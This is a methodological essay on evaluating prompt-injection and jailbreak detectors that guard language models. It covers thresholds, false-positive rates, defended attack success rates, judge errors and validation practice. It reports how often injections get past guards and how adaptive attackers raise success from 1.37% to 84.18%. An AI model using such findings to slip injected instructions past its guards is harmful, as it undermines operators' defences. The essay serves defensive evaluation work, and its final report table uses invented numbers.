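| Threshold | Recall | FPR | F1 on the test split | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
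| Main | 93.8% | 7.40% | 0.933 | 938 | 73,900 |
| Stricter | 83.5% | 0.88% | 0.906 | 835 | 8,800 |

The main threshold has the higher F1 on the test split. But if one page in 1,000 were an attack, F1 would be about 0.02 at the main threshold and 0.16 at the stricter one. The stricter threshold misses about 100 more attacks but avoids 65,000 false alarms, and many operators would accept that trade.

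### A respectable F1 for a useless detector

The test set in *SALLIE* has 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs, so a guard that flags every input has an F1 of 0.75.

PIShield, one of the rival detectors in that study, had an F1 of 0.70 with an FPR that rounds to 100% on both text and images. JailGuard, another rival, had a lower F1 of 0.61 but flagged only about 10% of harmless inputs. Although JailGuard missed more than half of the attacks, an operator could run it without blocking nearly every user.

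Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the FPR, doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.45 for PIShield, which is worse than guessing, and 0.68 for JailGuard.

### Recall without a false-positive rate

Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but it is informative only when reported with the FPR at the same threshold. On the documents with scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a recall of 78% at the threshold that Biswas froze, where its FPR was 14.5%. At a threshold with an FPR of 1%, its recall was only 32%.

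Missing answers can change both rates even when the threshold stays the same. When Chen and colleagues prompted Claude Fable 5.1 to classify pages, it refused on 42% of the HTML pages with an injection and 18% of the clean HTML pages. They report results with the refusals left out and with the refusals counted as flags. A guard could also let unclassified pages through, and the last row gives the calculated result for that case.

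| Treatment of refusals | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 6.5% |
| Counted as flags | 94% | 23.6% |
| Counted as passes | 52% | 5.3% |

Leaving out the refusals gives the best-looking pair of rates, but no operator could achieve those rates, because a guard has to either block or forward every page.

### From missed attacks to successful attacks

An attack on a guarded model normally has to get past the detector and then work on the model. The chance of both is

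defended ASR = (share of attacks missed) × (share of missed attacks that succeed)

Biswas measured both parts by running 210 documents with injected instructions through Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The table combines these results with the verdicts of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Its counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
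| Detector misses it | 52 | 65 | 117 |
| Detector catches it | 34 | 59 | 93 |
| Total | 86 | 124 | 210 |

With no detector, 86 of the 210 attacks succeed, or 41%. The detector misses 117 attacks (56%), and 52 of those succeed (44%), so the attack success rate with the detector is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 25%. Equivalently, the detector misses 60% of the 86 successful attacks, and 0.41 × 0.60 is also about 25%.

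For ReFuse, one minus recall is 56%, more than twice the defended attack success rate (ASR), because many of the attacks that reach the model fail. Comparing Shire and Kim's ASR, which is one minus recall, with ReFuse's defended ASR would therefore make ReFuse look better for reasons unrelated to its detectors.

Defended ASR also depends on the threshold. With a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless documents, the detector would catch 25 of the 210 attacks instead of 93. Assuming those 25 would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate, defended ASR would be about 36%, hardly better than the 41% with no detector.

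Multiplying the undefended ASR by the share of attacks missed gives a good estimate of the ASR a live test would measure only if the missed attacks are about as effective as the caught ones. This was true for Prompt Guard 2, where the estimate was 23% and the measured ASR was 25%.

Multiplying the undefended ASR by one minus recall, the shortcut, badly underestimates the defended ASR for BrowseSafe-Guard. Chen and colleagues tested the detector in front of an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using 1,024 tasks. Without the detector, the original injections succeeded on 4.00% of tasks. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with injections, so the shortcut predicts a defended ASR of 0.22%, or about two tasks. The measured ASR was 1.37%, or 14 tasks. Using one minus recall alone gives 5.47%, which is too high.

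The missed injections may have been more effective than average, or the agent may have behaved differently from one run to the next. Blocking a page also doesn't always stop the attack. When Chen and colleagues later let an attacker revise the injections, 14 of the 862 successful attacks happened on blocked pages, including some where the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task. If this can happen, the formula must also add the share of attacks caught times the share of caught attacks that still succeed.

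Attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the detector. In this experiment, the defended ASR rose from 1.37% to 84.18% with up to 64 attempts per task.

### The judge's threshold

Biswas judged whether each attack succeeded using simple programs where possible, for example checking for an emoji when the injection was meant to produce one, and a language model with a strict yes-or-no question for the rest. Biswas also ran the harmless documents and subtracted the rate at which the model showed the same behaviour without being attacked.

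Many judges give a score instead, so the researcher must choose another threshold. Suppose a detector misses 40% of attacks, and a judge rates the harmfulness of the model's replies to the missed attacks from 1 to 5. If 20% of these replies score 5, 15% score 4 and 15% score 3, then with the same detector and model, defended ASR is 8% when only a 5 counts as success, 14% when a 4 also counts, and 20% when a 3 does too.

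*BrowseSafe++* uses a strict and a lenient definition of attack success. In the 1,024-task experiment, an attack succeeds only if it achieves a goal fixed beforehand. In a separate experiment, a language model judges whether an agent followed an injection, and any movement toward the injected instruction counts, even if partial or unsuccessful. Under the strict definition, the original injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks. Under the lenient one, Claude Sonnet 5 followed an injection on at least 19.74% of pages, counting only injections it had itself flagged when asked to classify the page. The experiments also used different pages and tools, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

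Judges also make mistakes. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognises a share h of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed ones, then

measured ASR = h × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. A true attack success rate (ASR) of 40% is then reported as 39%, which is nearly right. A true ASR of 1% is reported as 5.9%, because most of the counted successes are false alarms. This is the same base-rate problem as with precision, and it affects strong defences most.

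*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge can reverse the order of two attacks if its error rates differ between them. As a hypothetical example, suppose attack A truly succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 25%. If the judge recognises 70% of A's successes and wrongly counts 5% of A's failures as successes, A's measured ASR is 24.5%. If it recognises 95% of B's successes and wrongly counts 10% of B's failures as successes, B's measured ASR is 31.3%. Error rates could plausibly differ in practice because attacks that produce garbled or evasive replies may be harder to judge than attacks that produce plain ones.

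### Are published attack success rates comparable?

Attack success rates (ASRs) often aren't comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on ASRs that measure different things, or measure the intended thing badly. They use measurement theory from the social sciences to set out when two ASRs can be compared.

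Some of the differences come from the experimental set-up. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which ASR changed materially with the size of the target model, the system prompt, the chat format, the model that writes the attacks and the number of attempts allowed. It adds that an attack method usually has its own settings, and that the ASR for one variant of the method is incomplete without information about how the others performed. A defender who tests a guard against only one variant could therefore get a low ASR because that variant is weak.

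The number of attempts alone can account for a large difference in attack success rate. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 73% of the time. But an average of 2% across requests doesn't imply 73%. If half of the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 2%, but 64 attempts succeed on only 46% of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns against applying this calculation to an average for this reason, and notes that adaptive attacks may not satisfy its assumptions.

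The safest way to compare two guards is to put them in front of the same model, with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. They also need the same false positive rate, since a guard can always lower its attack success rate by blocking more.

### A tuned detector against untuned rivals

Developers sometimes tune their own detector's threshold but leave a competing detector's at its default. For example, *SALLIE* uses validation data to set the thresholds for its own detector and several competing ones, but runs JailGuard with its published defaults.

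In the same paper, a version of SALLIE that runs on the model Phi-3.5 was first tested with a threshold chosen to suit two models at once. Its F1 on images was 0.50, below JailGuard's 0.64. Resetting only the threshold, using validation data for Phi-3.5, raised F1 to 0.99. There were no false alarms at either threshold, so recall must have risen from about 33% to 97.5%. JailGuard didn't get the same tuning, so it's unknown whether it would have improved as much, or at all.

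BrowseSafe-Guard had a similar advantage. Chen and colleagues set its threshold separately for each page format, using pages from the same source as the test split, but used a threshold of 0.5 for another detector, Jev. On Markdown, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 94% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.4%, while Jev caught 86% with a false positive rate of 12.2%.

In this case a better threshold couldn't have changed the order. Lowering Jev's threshold can't bring its FPR below 12.2%, and raising it can't bring its recall above 86%, so Jev can't match BrowseSafe-Guard's pair of rates at any threshold. The difference in F1, 0.87 against 0.93, could still have been smaller with a tuned threshold. (BrowseSafe-Guard also trained on pages from the benchmark, which is a separate advantage.)

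This reasoning works only when one detector is better on both rates. GPT-6 Astra caught 97% of attacks on the same pages but flagged 15.1% of clean ones. BrowseSafe-Guard has the higher F1, but an operator who cares mostly about missed attacks might prefer Astra.

### The same rule can give different false-positive rates

Tuning both detectors by the same rule is fairer, but it doesn't guarantee comparable operating points. *SALLIE* compares its detector with RCS-KCD, which also uses a model's internal states. Both thresholds had to keep the validation FPR at or below 0.1%. These are the test results on Phi-3.5, with RCS-KCD's averaged over three training runs. RCS-KCD's recall and the last row are calculated from the reported rates.

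| | SALLIE | RCS-KCD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | about 96% |
| FPR on text | 0.5% | 32% |
| FPR on images | 11% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| F1 if 1% of inputs were attacks | 0.24 | about 0.08 |

RCS-KCD has the higher F1, while SALLIE has the higher balanced accuracy, though by a margin too small to mean much. If attacks made up 1% of inputs, SALLIE's F1 would be about three times that of RCS-KCD. Which detector looks better therefore depends on the metric and the proportion of attacks in the test set.

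These rows don't show which detector better separates attacks from harmless inputs, because RCS-KCD caught more attacks but also flagged far more text. Comparing the detectors on this would require both recalls at the same realised FPR, or both ROC curves.

The limit probably failed on text because the validation and test data differed. Nearly all the harmless validation texts were multiple-choice exam questions, while the harmless test texts were reading questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. The average also hides differences between training runs. In one run, RCS-KCD flagged 347 of the 600 harmless test texts, while SALLIE flagged three.

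### A new threshold for every benchmark

When Goehausen and Sousa reset the threshold of their detector, Gate, on each dataset, they gave it an advantage that a detector with one threshold wouldn't have. With one threshold for all 16 datasets, Gate had an F1 of 80.2% on 125 inputs from BIPIA, 7.8 points below the 88.0% that a rival's developers had reported for their own product. When they reset the threshold on those 125 inputs to match the rival's FPR, Gate's F1 was 91.9%, 3.9 points above the rival's.

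Matching the FPR is reasonable, and the paper labels these results clearly. However, the table shows such a result against a rival only if the reset raises Gate's score, and it omits the line if every available reset would lower the score. The reset scores in that column can therefore only help Gate.

The single threshold isn't fully independent of the results either. Goehausen and Sousa give two conflicting accounts of how they chose it. According to their abstract, they picked it on the predictions they report, and this account fits the details better. The other account describes a validation procedure that maximises F1 with no limit on false alarms. That procedure typically gives a threshold of 0.5, which they report as an alternative to their headline threshold. The headline threshold gives an F1 of 97.4% and an FPR of 1.0%.

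The headline FPR of 1.0% thus results from the selection rule and is not an independent test of it. Judging from the reported rates, about 3,300 of the 12,111 inputs are harmless, so with sampling error alone, the true FPR on similar data could be roughly 0.7% to 1.4%.

Which of Gate's two thresholds has the higher F1 also depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 98.7% and the false positive rate is 4.2%. This F1 is higher than at the headline threshold, despite four times as many false alarms. About 73% of the inputs are attacks, and if fewer than about 46% were, the headline threshold would have the higher F1.

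Separate thresholds are legitimate when the operator can set them. According to Goehausen and Sousa, their competitor Lakera advertises an FPR of 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on its own benchmark after calibration for each customer. On one public benchmark, others measured its FPR at 29.5%. A customer with enough labelled traffic might get close to the advertised rate, but one who installs the product without calibrating it has no reason to expect that.

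### Thresholds chosen with the test labels

Oracle thresholds are also common in research on time-series anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in data such as server loads or sensor readings. Researchers often try every threshold on the test data and report the highest F1.

A detector's best F1 on a test set is optimistic because the threshold is chosen using the same data. It also can't fall below the F1 for flagging everything, so even random scores would reach at least 0.75 on a test set like the one in *SALLIE*. Comparing one detector's best F1 with another's F1 at a threshold fixed beforehand gives the first detector both advantages.

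Giving every detector an oracle threshold makes the comparison more even, but it hides how hard it is to find a good threshold without the labels. For example, SALLIE's image detector on Phi-3.5 would get the same best F1, at least 0.99, whether its developers chose the threshold that caught a third of the attacks or the one that caught nearly all of them.

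## How should the data be split and the results reported?

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding beforehand which data may influence which choice. The work then goes in this order:

1. Put related prompts into groups. A group holds an original prompt, its paraphrases, translations and encoded versions, and any other prompts built from the same template or document.
2. Divide the groups at random into training, validation and test splits, so that no group ends up in two splits. Keep the external sets apart.
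3. Train the detectors on the training split.
4. Choose the rescaling, weights and threshold on the validation split.
5. Freeze the whole guard and write the setting down.
6. Run the test split once.
7. Run every external set at the same setting.

Grouping related prompts comes before splitting the data, because a random split of single prompts can put an original and its paraphrases in different splits. Suppose each original has four paraphrases, and 60% of prompts go to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. A test prompt then has a 97% chance of having at least one of its four relatives in the training split. Goehausen and Sousa's similarity test finds many related prompts, and most of the rest can be identified from records of where each prompt came from. Nikolaidis and colleagues avoided the problem by using one recording per patient.

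The developer has to plan the number of attacks and the number of harmless inputs separately. If a guard's recall is near 0.90, estimating it to within 3 points at 95% confidence takes about 385 independent test attacks. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse, had standard errors of 3.2 to 3.4 points for sensitivity, measured on 226 cases, and 0.6 to 0.9 points for specificity, measured on 1,711 non-cases.

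The developer has to freeze the weights, threshold and rescaling, as well as the detector versions, any prompts the detectors use and the rule for handling a missing score. Sauer and colleagues warn that re-estimating preprocessing parameters on new data can invalidate a model.

If the test result is disappointing, the developer can change the guard, but the new version needs a fresh test split. If the developer finds a programming error and reruns the test, the report should include both results.

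### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

With 200 attacks in total, a test split of 40 would leave a 95% margin of about 9 points on a recall of 0.90. Nested cross-validation gets a test result out of every attack instead. For two finished detectors with stored scores, it works like this:

1. Divide the groups into five folds, each with about 40 attacks and 200 harmless inputs.
2. Hold out one fold and search all 1,111 settings on the other four.
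3. Apply the winner unchanged to the held-out fold and record the four cells.
4. Repeat until every fold has been held out once.
5. Add up the five sets of counts and compute recall, FPR and F1 from the totals.
6. Run the search once more on all 1,200 inputs, and release the setting it returns.

A developer who also trains the detectors or a combiner needs a second loop inside step 2. Nikolaidis and colleagues used three inner folds. In each outer round, they trained their five networks on 40 of the 60 training patients and scored the other 20, rotating until all 60 had scores from networks not trained on them. They trained the combiner on those scores, retrained the networks on all 60 patients, and then scored the 30 held-out patients. If the networks had scored their own training patients, the most overfitted network would have looked the most accurate, and the combiner would have given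 it too much weight.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured what goes wrong without the outer loop. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. On each dataset they tuned a classifier by ordinary cross-validation, kept the parameter value with the lowest error, and reported that error. They then tested the tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

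| Classifier on noise | Average reported error | Average true error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids (one tuned parameter) | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine (two tuned parameters) | 41.7% | 50.0% |

For both classifiers, the reported error was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Nested cross-validation of the shrunken centroids gave an average error of 54.2%, which is much closer to the true error and errs on the side of caution.

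The extra 4.2 points probably arose because Varma and Simon's outer loop left out one sample at a time. The remaining 39 samples always included fewer from the left-out sample's class than from the other, so a classifier that favored the larger class got the left-out sample wrong. Varma and Simon attribute the gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because every classifier has a true error of 50% on pure noise. Their explanation is more plausible for a second experiment with real differences between the classes, in which the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error 32.0%. Larger folds with the same share of attacks in each avoid the imbalance caused by leaving out one sample.

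The idea predates this experiment. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess that choice.

Like leave-one-dataset-out testing, nested cross-validation evaluates the method of choosing a setting rather than the specific setting the developer releases. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about models built from gene data. The report should therefore list the setting from each fold. If the thresholds range from 0.3 to 0.8, the average result is a poor guide to how any one of them performs.

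### A bootstrap that repeats the search

The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, used it to repeat only the selection step, on predictions already stored. This needs no further training and works for any metric. For the running example:

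1. Draw 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs with replacement.
2. Run the whole search on the drawn inputs, including the tie rule.
3. Score the winner on the inputs that the draw left out, on average about 74 attacks and 368 harmless inputs.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results.

Like nested cross-validation, this method estimates how well the search usually does. It is slightly pessimistic because each draw contains only about 126 different attacks. The detectors must not have trained on any of the inputs, or their scores will be too good before the search begins. If the data contains related prompts, the developer should draw whole groups of them. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a similar method that draws whole cross-validation folds, mainly to save computing time.

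Another version estimates the selection optimism and subtracts it. For each draw, the developer subtracts the winning setting's F1 on the original 1,200 inputs from its F1 on the drawn inputs. If F1 averages 0.862 on the drawn inputs and 0.846 on the original ones, the estimated optimism is 0.016, which lowers the validation F1 from 0.851 to 0.835.

The correction has to apply to the number that the search inflated. *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease* (2026), a study of a blood marker for liver cancer, corrected the marker's AUC from 0.7538 to 0.7530. Calculating the AUC of a single marker involved no fitting, so there was no selection optimism to remove, and the small correction should not reassure readers. The study did choose the marker's cut-off from the data, and the cut-off's 95% range over 1,000 resamples was 59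 to 716 units.

*Beyond Modified Transudates* (2026), on a test for a viral disease in cats, also found that the best cut-off varied much more than AUC. Over 3,000 resamples, the best cut-off had a 95% range of 3.62 to 17.42, while AUC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990. The researchers had fixed a cut-off of 7.54 beforehand. When they searched their own data for the best cut-off, they got 6.30, which gave exactly the same sensitivity and specificity as 7.54. They kept 7.54 as their main result and labelled the search exploratory.

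According to *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, researchers very rarely estimate how much their chosen cut-off would vary.

### Intervals that leave out the search

Suppose a developer sets a detector's threshold at a measured FPR of 1% on 1,000 harmless inputs, then measures recall on 200 attacks. The detector's scores are normally distributed, and it catches 70% of attacks when its true FPR is 1%. At a fixed threshold, the measured recall has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is 6.4 points.

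But a different sample of 1,000 harmless inputs would have given a different threshold, and that alone shifts the true recall by about 4.1 points either way. With both sources of error included, the standard error is 5.2 points and the margin is 10.2. The narrower margin is correct for the recall of the one frozen threshold, but it is too narrow for the claim that the detector catches 70% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, which is how readers usually interpret such a result.

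If the same attacks also helped to choose the threshold, the interval has the wrong centre as well as the wrong width. Subtracting the estimated optimism fixes the centre, but the correction is itself uncertain. *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) therefore proposes a two-stage bootstrap, which repeats the entire correction inside every resample. With 1,000 outer and 200 inner draws, this takes 200,000 searches, which is still feasible on stored scores. In the paper's simulations, these intervals were wider than ordinary bootstrap intervals and contained the true value more often.

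Even this may not be enough. In the simulations in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026), some 95% intervals almost never contained the true value of one performance measure, and two-stage intervals also had coverage well below 95%. Both papers study fitted medical prediction models, so the figures don't carry over directly to a search for weights, but they are a good reason to prefer a fresh test split whenever there is enough data for one. With the weights and thresholds frozen, an ordinary binomial interval then works for recall and FPR, provided the inputs are independent.

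### Using a test split more than once

Developers often test a guard, improve it after seeing the result, and test it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading this can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. An imaginary analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either, then added up the best 500 with equal weights. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the test set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

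The analyst went wrong just by choosing which features to include, without tuning any weights or threshold. A developer makes the same mistake by using the test split to decide which detectors to include in an ensemble.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. The analyst submits a quantity such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its value on the training and test sets. If the two are close, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a noisy limit, it returns the test value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning values. In the experiment this prevented the overfitting, but the returned values could be off by about 4 points.

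The formal guarantee requires far more data than detector benchmarks have. For 100 questions, answers within 5 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, the formula from Dwork and colleagues requires about 5.5 million test examples. They say these values are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment.

A simpler result in the same paper is more useful for a small benchmark. If the developer has received k yes-or-no answers from the test split, those answers can have led to at most 2^k different versions of the guard. Allowing for all of them widens the worst-case margin by a known amount. The margins below are for the recall of an eleventh version, at 95% confidence:

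| What the developer learned from the ten earlier runs | 200 attacks | 2,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Pass or fail | 16.3 points | 5.2 points |
| The exact number of attacks caught | 37.7 points | 14.1 points |

These are upper limits, and the usual error is much smaller. Still, they are a good reason to have a colleague hold the test labels and report only whether a version meets the target. A developer who reads the missed attacks and writes fixes for them learns more from the test set than any row of the table allows for.

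Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply a similar idea to the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. Their program releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the version without adjustable parameters, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. If the two guards being compared disagree on 24 of 1,200 test inputs, the new one must be right on at least 15 of those 24 to count as an improvement.

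One test of the Ladder was an attack that submitted random guesses, kept those that scored at least 50%, and then submitted their majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard gives this vote a high score, although it does no better than chance on other data. With a test split of 1,200 inputs, 100 guesses would raise the reported accuracy to about 56%, and 1,200 guesses to about 71%. The Ladder kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. On 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

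### Does the evidence from Kaggle apply?

Real competitions have shown less overfitting than these experiments suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their score on a public part of the test set each time they submit, and their score on a private part decides the winner. If repeated use of the public part caused overfitting, public scores would exceed private ones.

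Public scores mostly weren't inflated. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average differences between public and private scores lay mainly between −2 and +2 points and were roughly symmetric around zero, even though the largest competition had over 35,000 entries. Among the top tenth of entries, public scores were about 1 point too high in one of the four largest competitions. Blum and Hardt explain that if people use the test set only to check whether a new version scores well above the last one, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

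Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One had a public test set of 90 examples, two had private test sets of 209 and 100, and one had about 4,000 examples recorded from only seven people. In the fifth, the public and private test sets weren't random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

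A detector benchmark with 200 attacks resembles the outlier competitions more than the rest. With so few examples, it is hard to tell overfitting from chance. This is a fair reason to leave such competitions out of a study of overfitting, but it doesn't make their public scores any more reliable.

A 1-point gap hardly changes an accuracy of 90%, but it doubles an FPR of 1%. Kaggle entrants also can't see the test labels, while developers can usually read every prompt their guard got wrong.

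The reassurance therefore applies to a benchmark with thousands of independent prompts in each class, hidden labels, and a measure such as accuracy that depends on all of the prompts, but not to a claim about a 0.1% FPR or a dataset in which a few dozen templates produced thousands of prompts. Kaggle normally draws the public and private parts from the same source, so the study doesn't test whether results hold on external data. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that shifts in the data are a bigger problem than reuse.

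### A study that discloses its choices

*From Detection to Decision*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, is a good example of how to describe what each piece of data was for. They tested two-stage guards. The first stage is a gate, one of several injection detectors, which allows or blocks the inputs it classifies with high confidence. It sends the rest to a reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5.

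| Data | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt development | 1,000 | Choose one of three prompts for the reviewer |
| Gate calibration | 2,000 | Fit the gate's probabilities and its limits for allowing, blocking and deferring |
| Reviewer calibration | 1,000 | Fit the reviewer's probabilities |
| Feasibility check | 1,000 | Check that the protocol works |
| Final run | 47,611 | Measure everything at frozen settings |

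They give class counts for the final run, 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless inputs, and break them down by source. They also state that inputs with equal probability always cross the threshold together.

Lan and colleagues' main result is the share of inputs that the gate must send to the reviewer for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks. This share was 91.9% for the best gate and 92.6% for the worst. They needed the labels of the final run to find these points, so they call each one a descriptive statistic and not a deployable threshold, whereas many papers would have presented the same number as the system's operating point.

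The study's disclosures make its weaknesses easy to find. It reports no confidence intervals. At the best gate's crossing point, the system missed about 419 of 41,981 attacks (0.998%). If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.90% to 1.10%, so the true rate could easily be above the target. They probably aren't independent, since 86% come from a single benchmark, and Lan and colleagues warn that transformed examples may be related. If the full set carried only as much information as about 840 independent attacks, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.1. For this reason, Lan and colleagues decline to rank the three gates, whose results differ by less than a point.

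The reviewer's threshold is a larger problem. On its calibration split, the reviewer missed no attacks but had an FPR of 98.6%. A reviewer that blocks everything would also miss no attacks, so an objective that puts missed attacks first also needs a limit on false alarms. The main text gives totals for the calibration splits but no class counts, so a reader can't judge how strongly zero misses supports a low miss rate. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.6% if the split had 500 attacks and 5.8% if it had 50.

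At the crossing points, the whole system flagged 41% to 46% of harmless inputs, far below 98.6%. Either the reviewer was less strict on the final data, or the gate had already allowed most of the harmless inputs. Reporting the reviewer's own FPR on the final run would show which explanation is correct.

The results also lack a trivial baseline, such as blocking every input. With the illustrative costs that Lan and colleagues use (1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review), the best gate costs 1.387 per input at its crossing point. Blocking every input would cost only 0.118, because 88% of the inputs are attacks and the only cost comes from false alarms on the rest. Lan and colleagues warn that neither the costs nor the mix of inputs should be carried over to real use, and this comparison shows how much the results depend on the mix.

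### Actual and minimum cost

Speaker-recognition systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, and they need a threshold just as a guard does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, has tested them since 1996. Its plan for the 2016 evaluation scores each system by a normalised cost. In the terms used for guards, it is

cost = share of attacks missed + β × FPR

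where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack) × (1 − b)/b, and b is the base rate. A guard that flags nothing has a cost of 1.

NIST computes this cost in two ways. The actual cost uses a threshold of log β, fixed before the evaluation. This threshold gives the lowest possible cost if a system's scores are true log-likelihood ratios. The minimum cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost on the evaluation data, so it is an oracle result. The difference between the two is the extra cost caused by a misplaced threshold.

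Suppose a missed attack costs as much as ten false alarms and 1% of inputs are attacks, so that β is 9.9. In the running example with w = 0.5, the costs are:

| t | Attacks missed | FPR | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 15.0% | 4.0% | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 25.0% | 1.0% | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 0.2% | 0.42 |

If the developer had frozen t at 0.50, the actual cost would be 0.55, and the minimum cost among these four thresholds would be 0.35. More than a third of the actual cost (0.20 of 0.55) would come from the choice of threshold rather than from the detectors. If the minimum had also been near 0.55, changing the threshold would not have helped.

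The evaluation plans have other features worth copying. In 2016, NIST split the data into 16 parts by language, sex and recording conditions, and averaged the costs of the parts so that good results on a large part couldn't hide a failure on a small one. NIST's 2021 plan lists measuring "system-calibrated performance" as its first objective.

Low error rates also caused trouble in this field. For the 2010 evaluation, NIST changed its cost formula by two orders of magnitude, which made false alarms matter far more. Brümmer and de Villiers (2013) recall in *The BOSARIS Toolkit* that entrants didn't know how to calibrate their systems and organisers had too few trials to measure them. One team, in *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*, followed the rule that a test should produce at least 30 false alarms, and found that calibration generally broke down below that number. With 30 false alarms,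 the standard error is about 18% of the measured rate. To get that many from a guard, a test needs about 3,000 independent harmless inputs at an FPR of 1%, and 30,000 at 0.1%.

### What to report

- The search space and the number of settings tried, including informal attempts such as other rescalings, detectors or prompts.
- The objective, any limits on it, and the rule for breaking ties.
- The number of attacks, harmless inputs and groups in each split, and the source of each external set.
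- Validation, test and external results at the frozen setting, side by side, with any reset thresholds in a separate table.
- Baselines on the same test inputs: each detector at its default cut-off, equal weights with their own threshold, and flagging everything or nothing.
- A threshold sweep, so that readers with other costs can find their own operating point.
- Confidence intervals, with a statement of whether they cover the search or only the frozen setting, and whether they allow for related prompts.
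- The base rate in the data, the base rate expected in use, and the precision at both.
- For ASR, the denominator, the number of attempts per attack, the guarded model and the rule for judging success.
- The actual and minimum cost on each set that contains both classes, with the value of β.

A report can cover all of this in about a page. Every number in the following model report is invented.

| Item | Model report (invented numbers) |
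|---|---|
| Guard | Detectors A and B, standardised on harmless validation inputs. Flags an input when 0.75 × A + 0.25 × B is at least 1.90. An input with a missing score counts as flagged. |
| Search | 2 rescalings × 5 weights × 101 thresholds = 1,010 settings. No other options tried. |
| Objective | Highest validation recall with a validation FPR of at most 0.5%. Ties go to the higher threshold. |
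| Grouping | One prompt kept from each group of related prompts. |
| Baselines on the test split | Equal weights: recall 79.0%, FPR 0.8%. Detector A at its default cut-off: recall 71.0%, FPR 2.5%. |
| Tuned against equal weights | Tuned weights caught 12 attacks that equal weights missed, and missed 8 that equal weights caught. No clear gain from tuning. |
| Sweep on the test split | t = 1.60: recall 88.0%, FPR 2.1%. t = 1.90: 80.0%, 0.7%. t = 2.20: 66.0%, 0.1%. |
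| Precision | 95.8% on the test split, where 16.7% of inputs are attacks. 36% at the expected base rate of 0.5%. |
| ASR | 28 of all 400 test attacks (7.0%) passed the guard and succeeded, with one attempt each on model M and a program judging success. Without the guard, 120 succeeded (30.0%). |
| Cost, with β = 9.95 | Test split: actual 0.27, minimum 0.26. Emails: actual 0.64, minimum 0.52. |

The results at the frozen setting are also invented and go in a separate table. The 95% intervals apply only to the frozen setting. The validation row has no interval because the search used the validation data.

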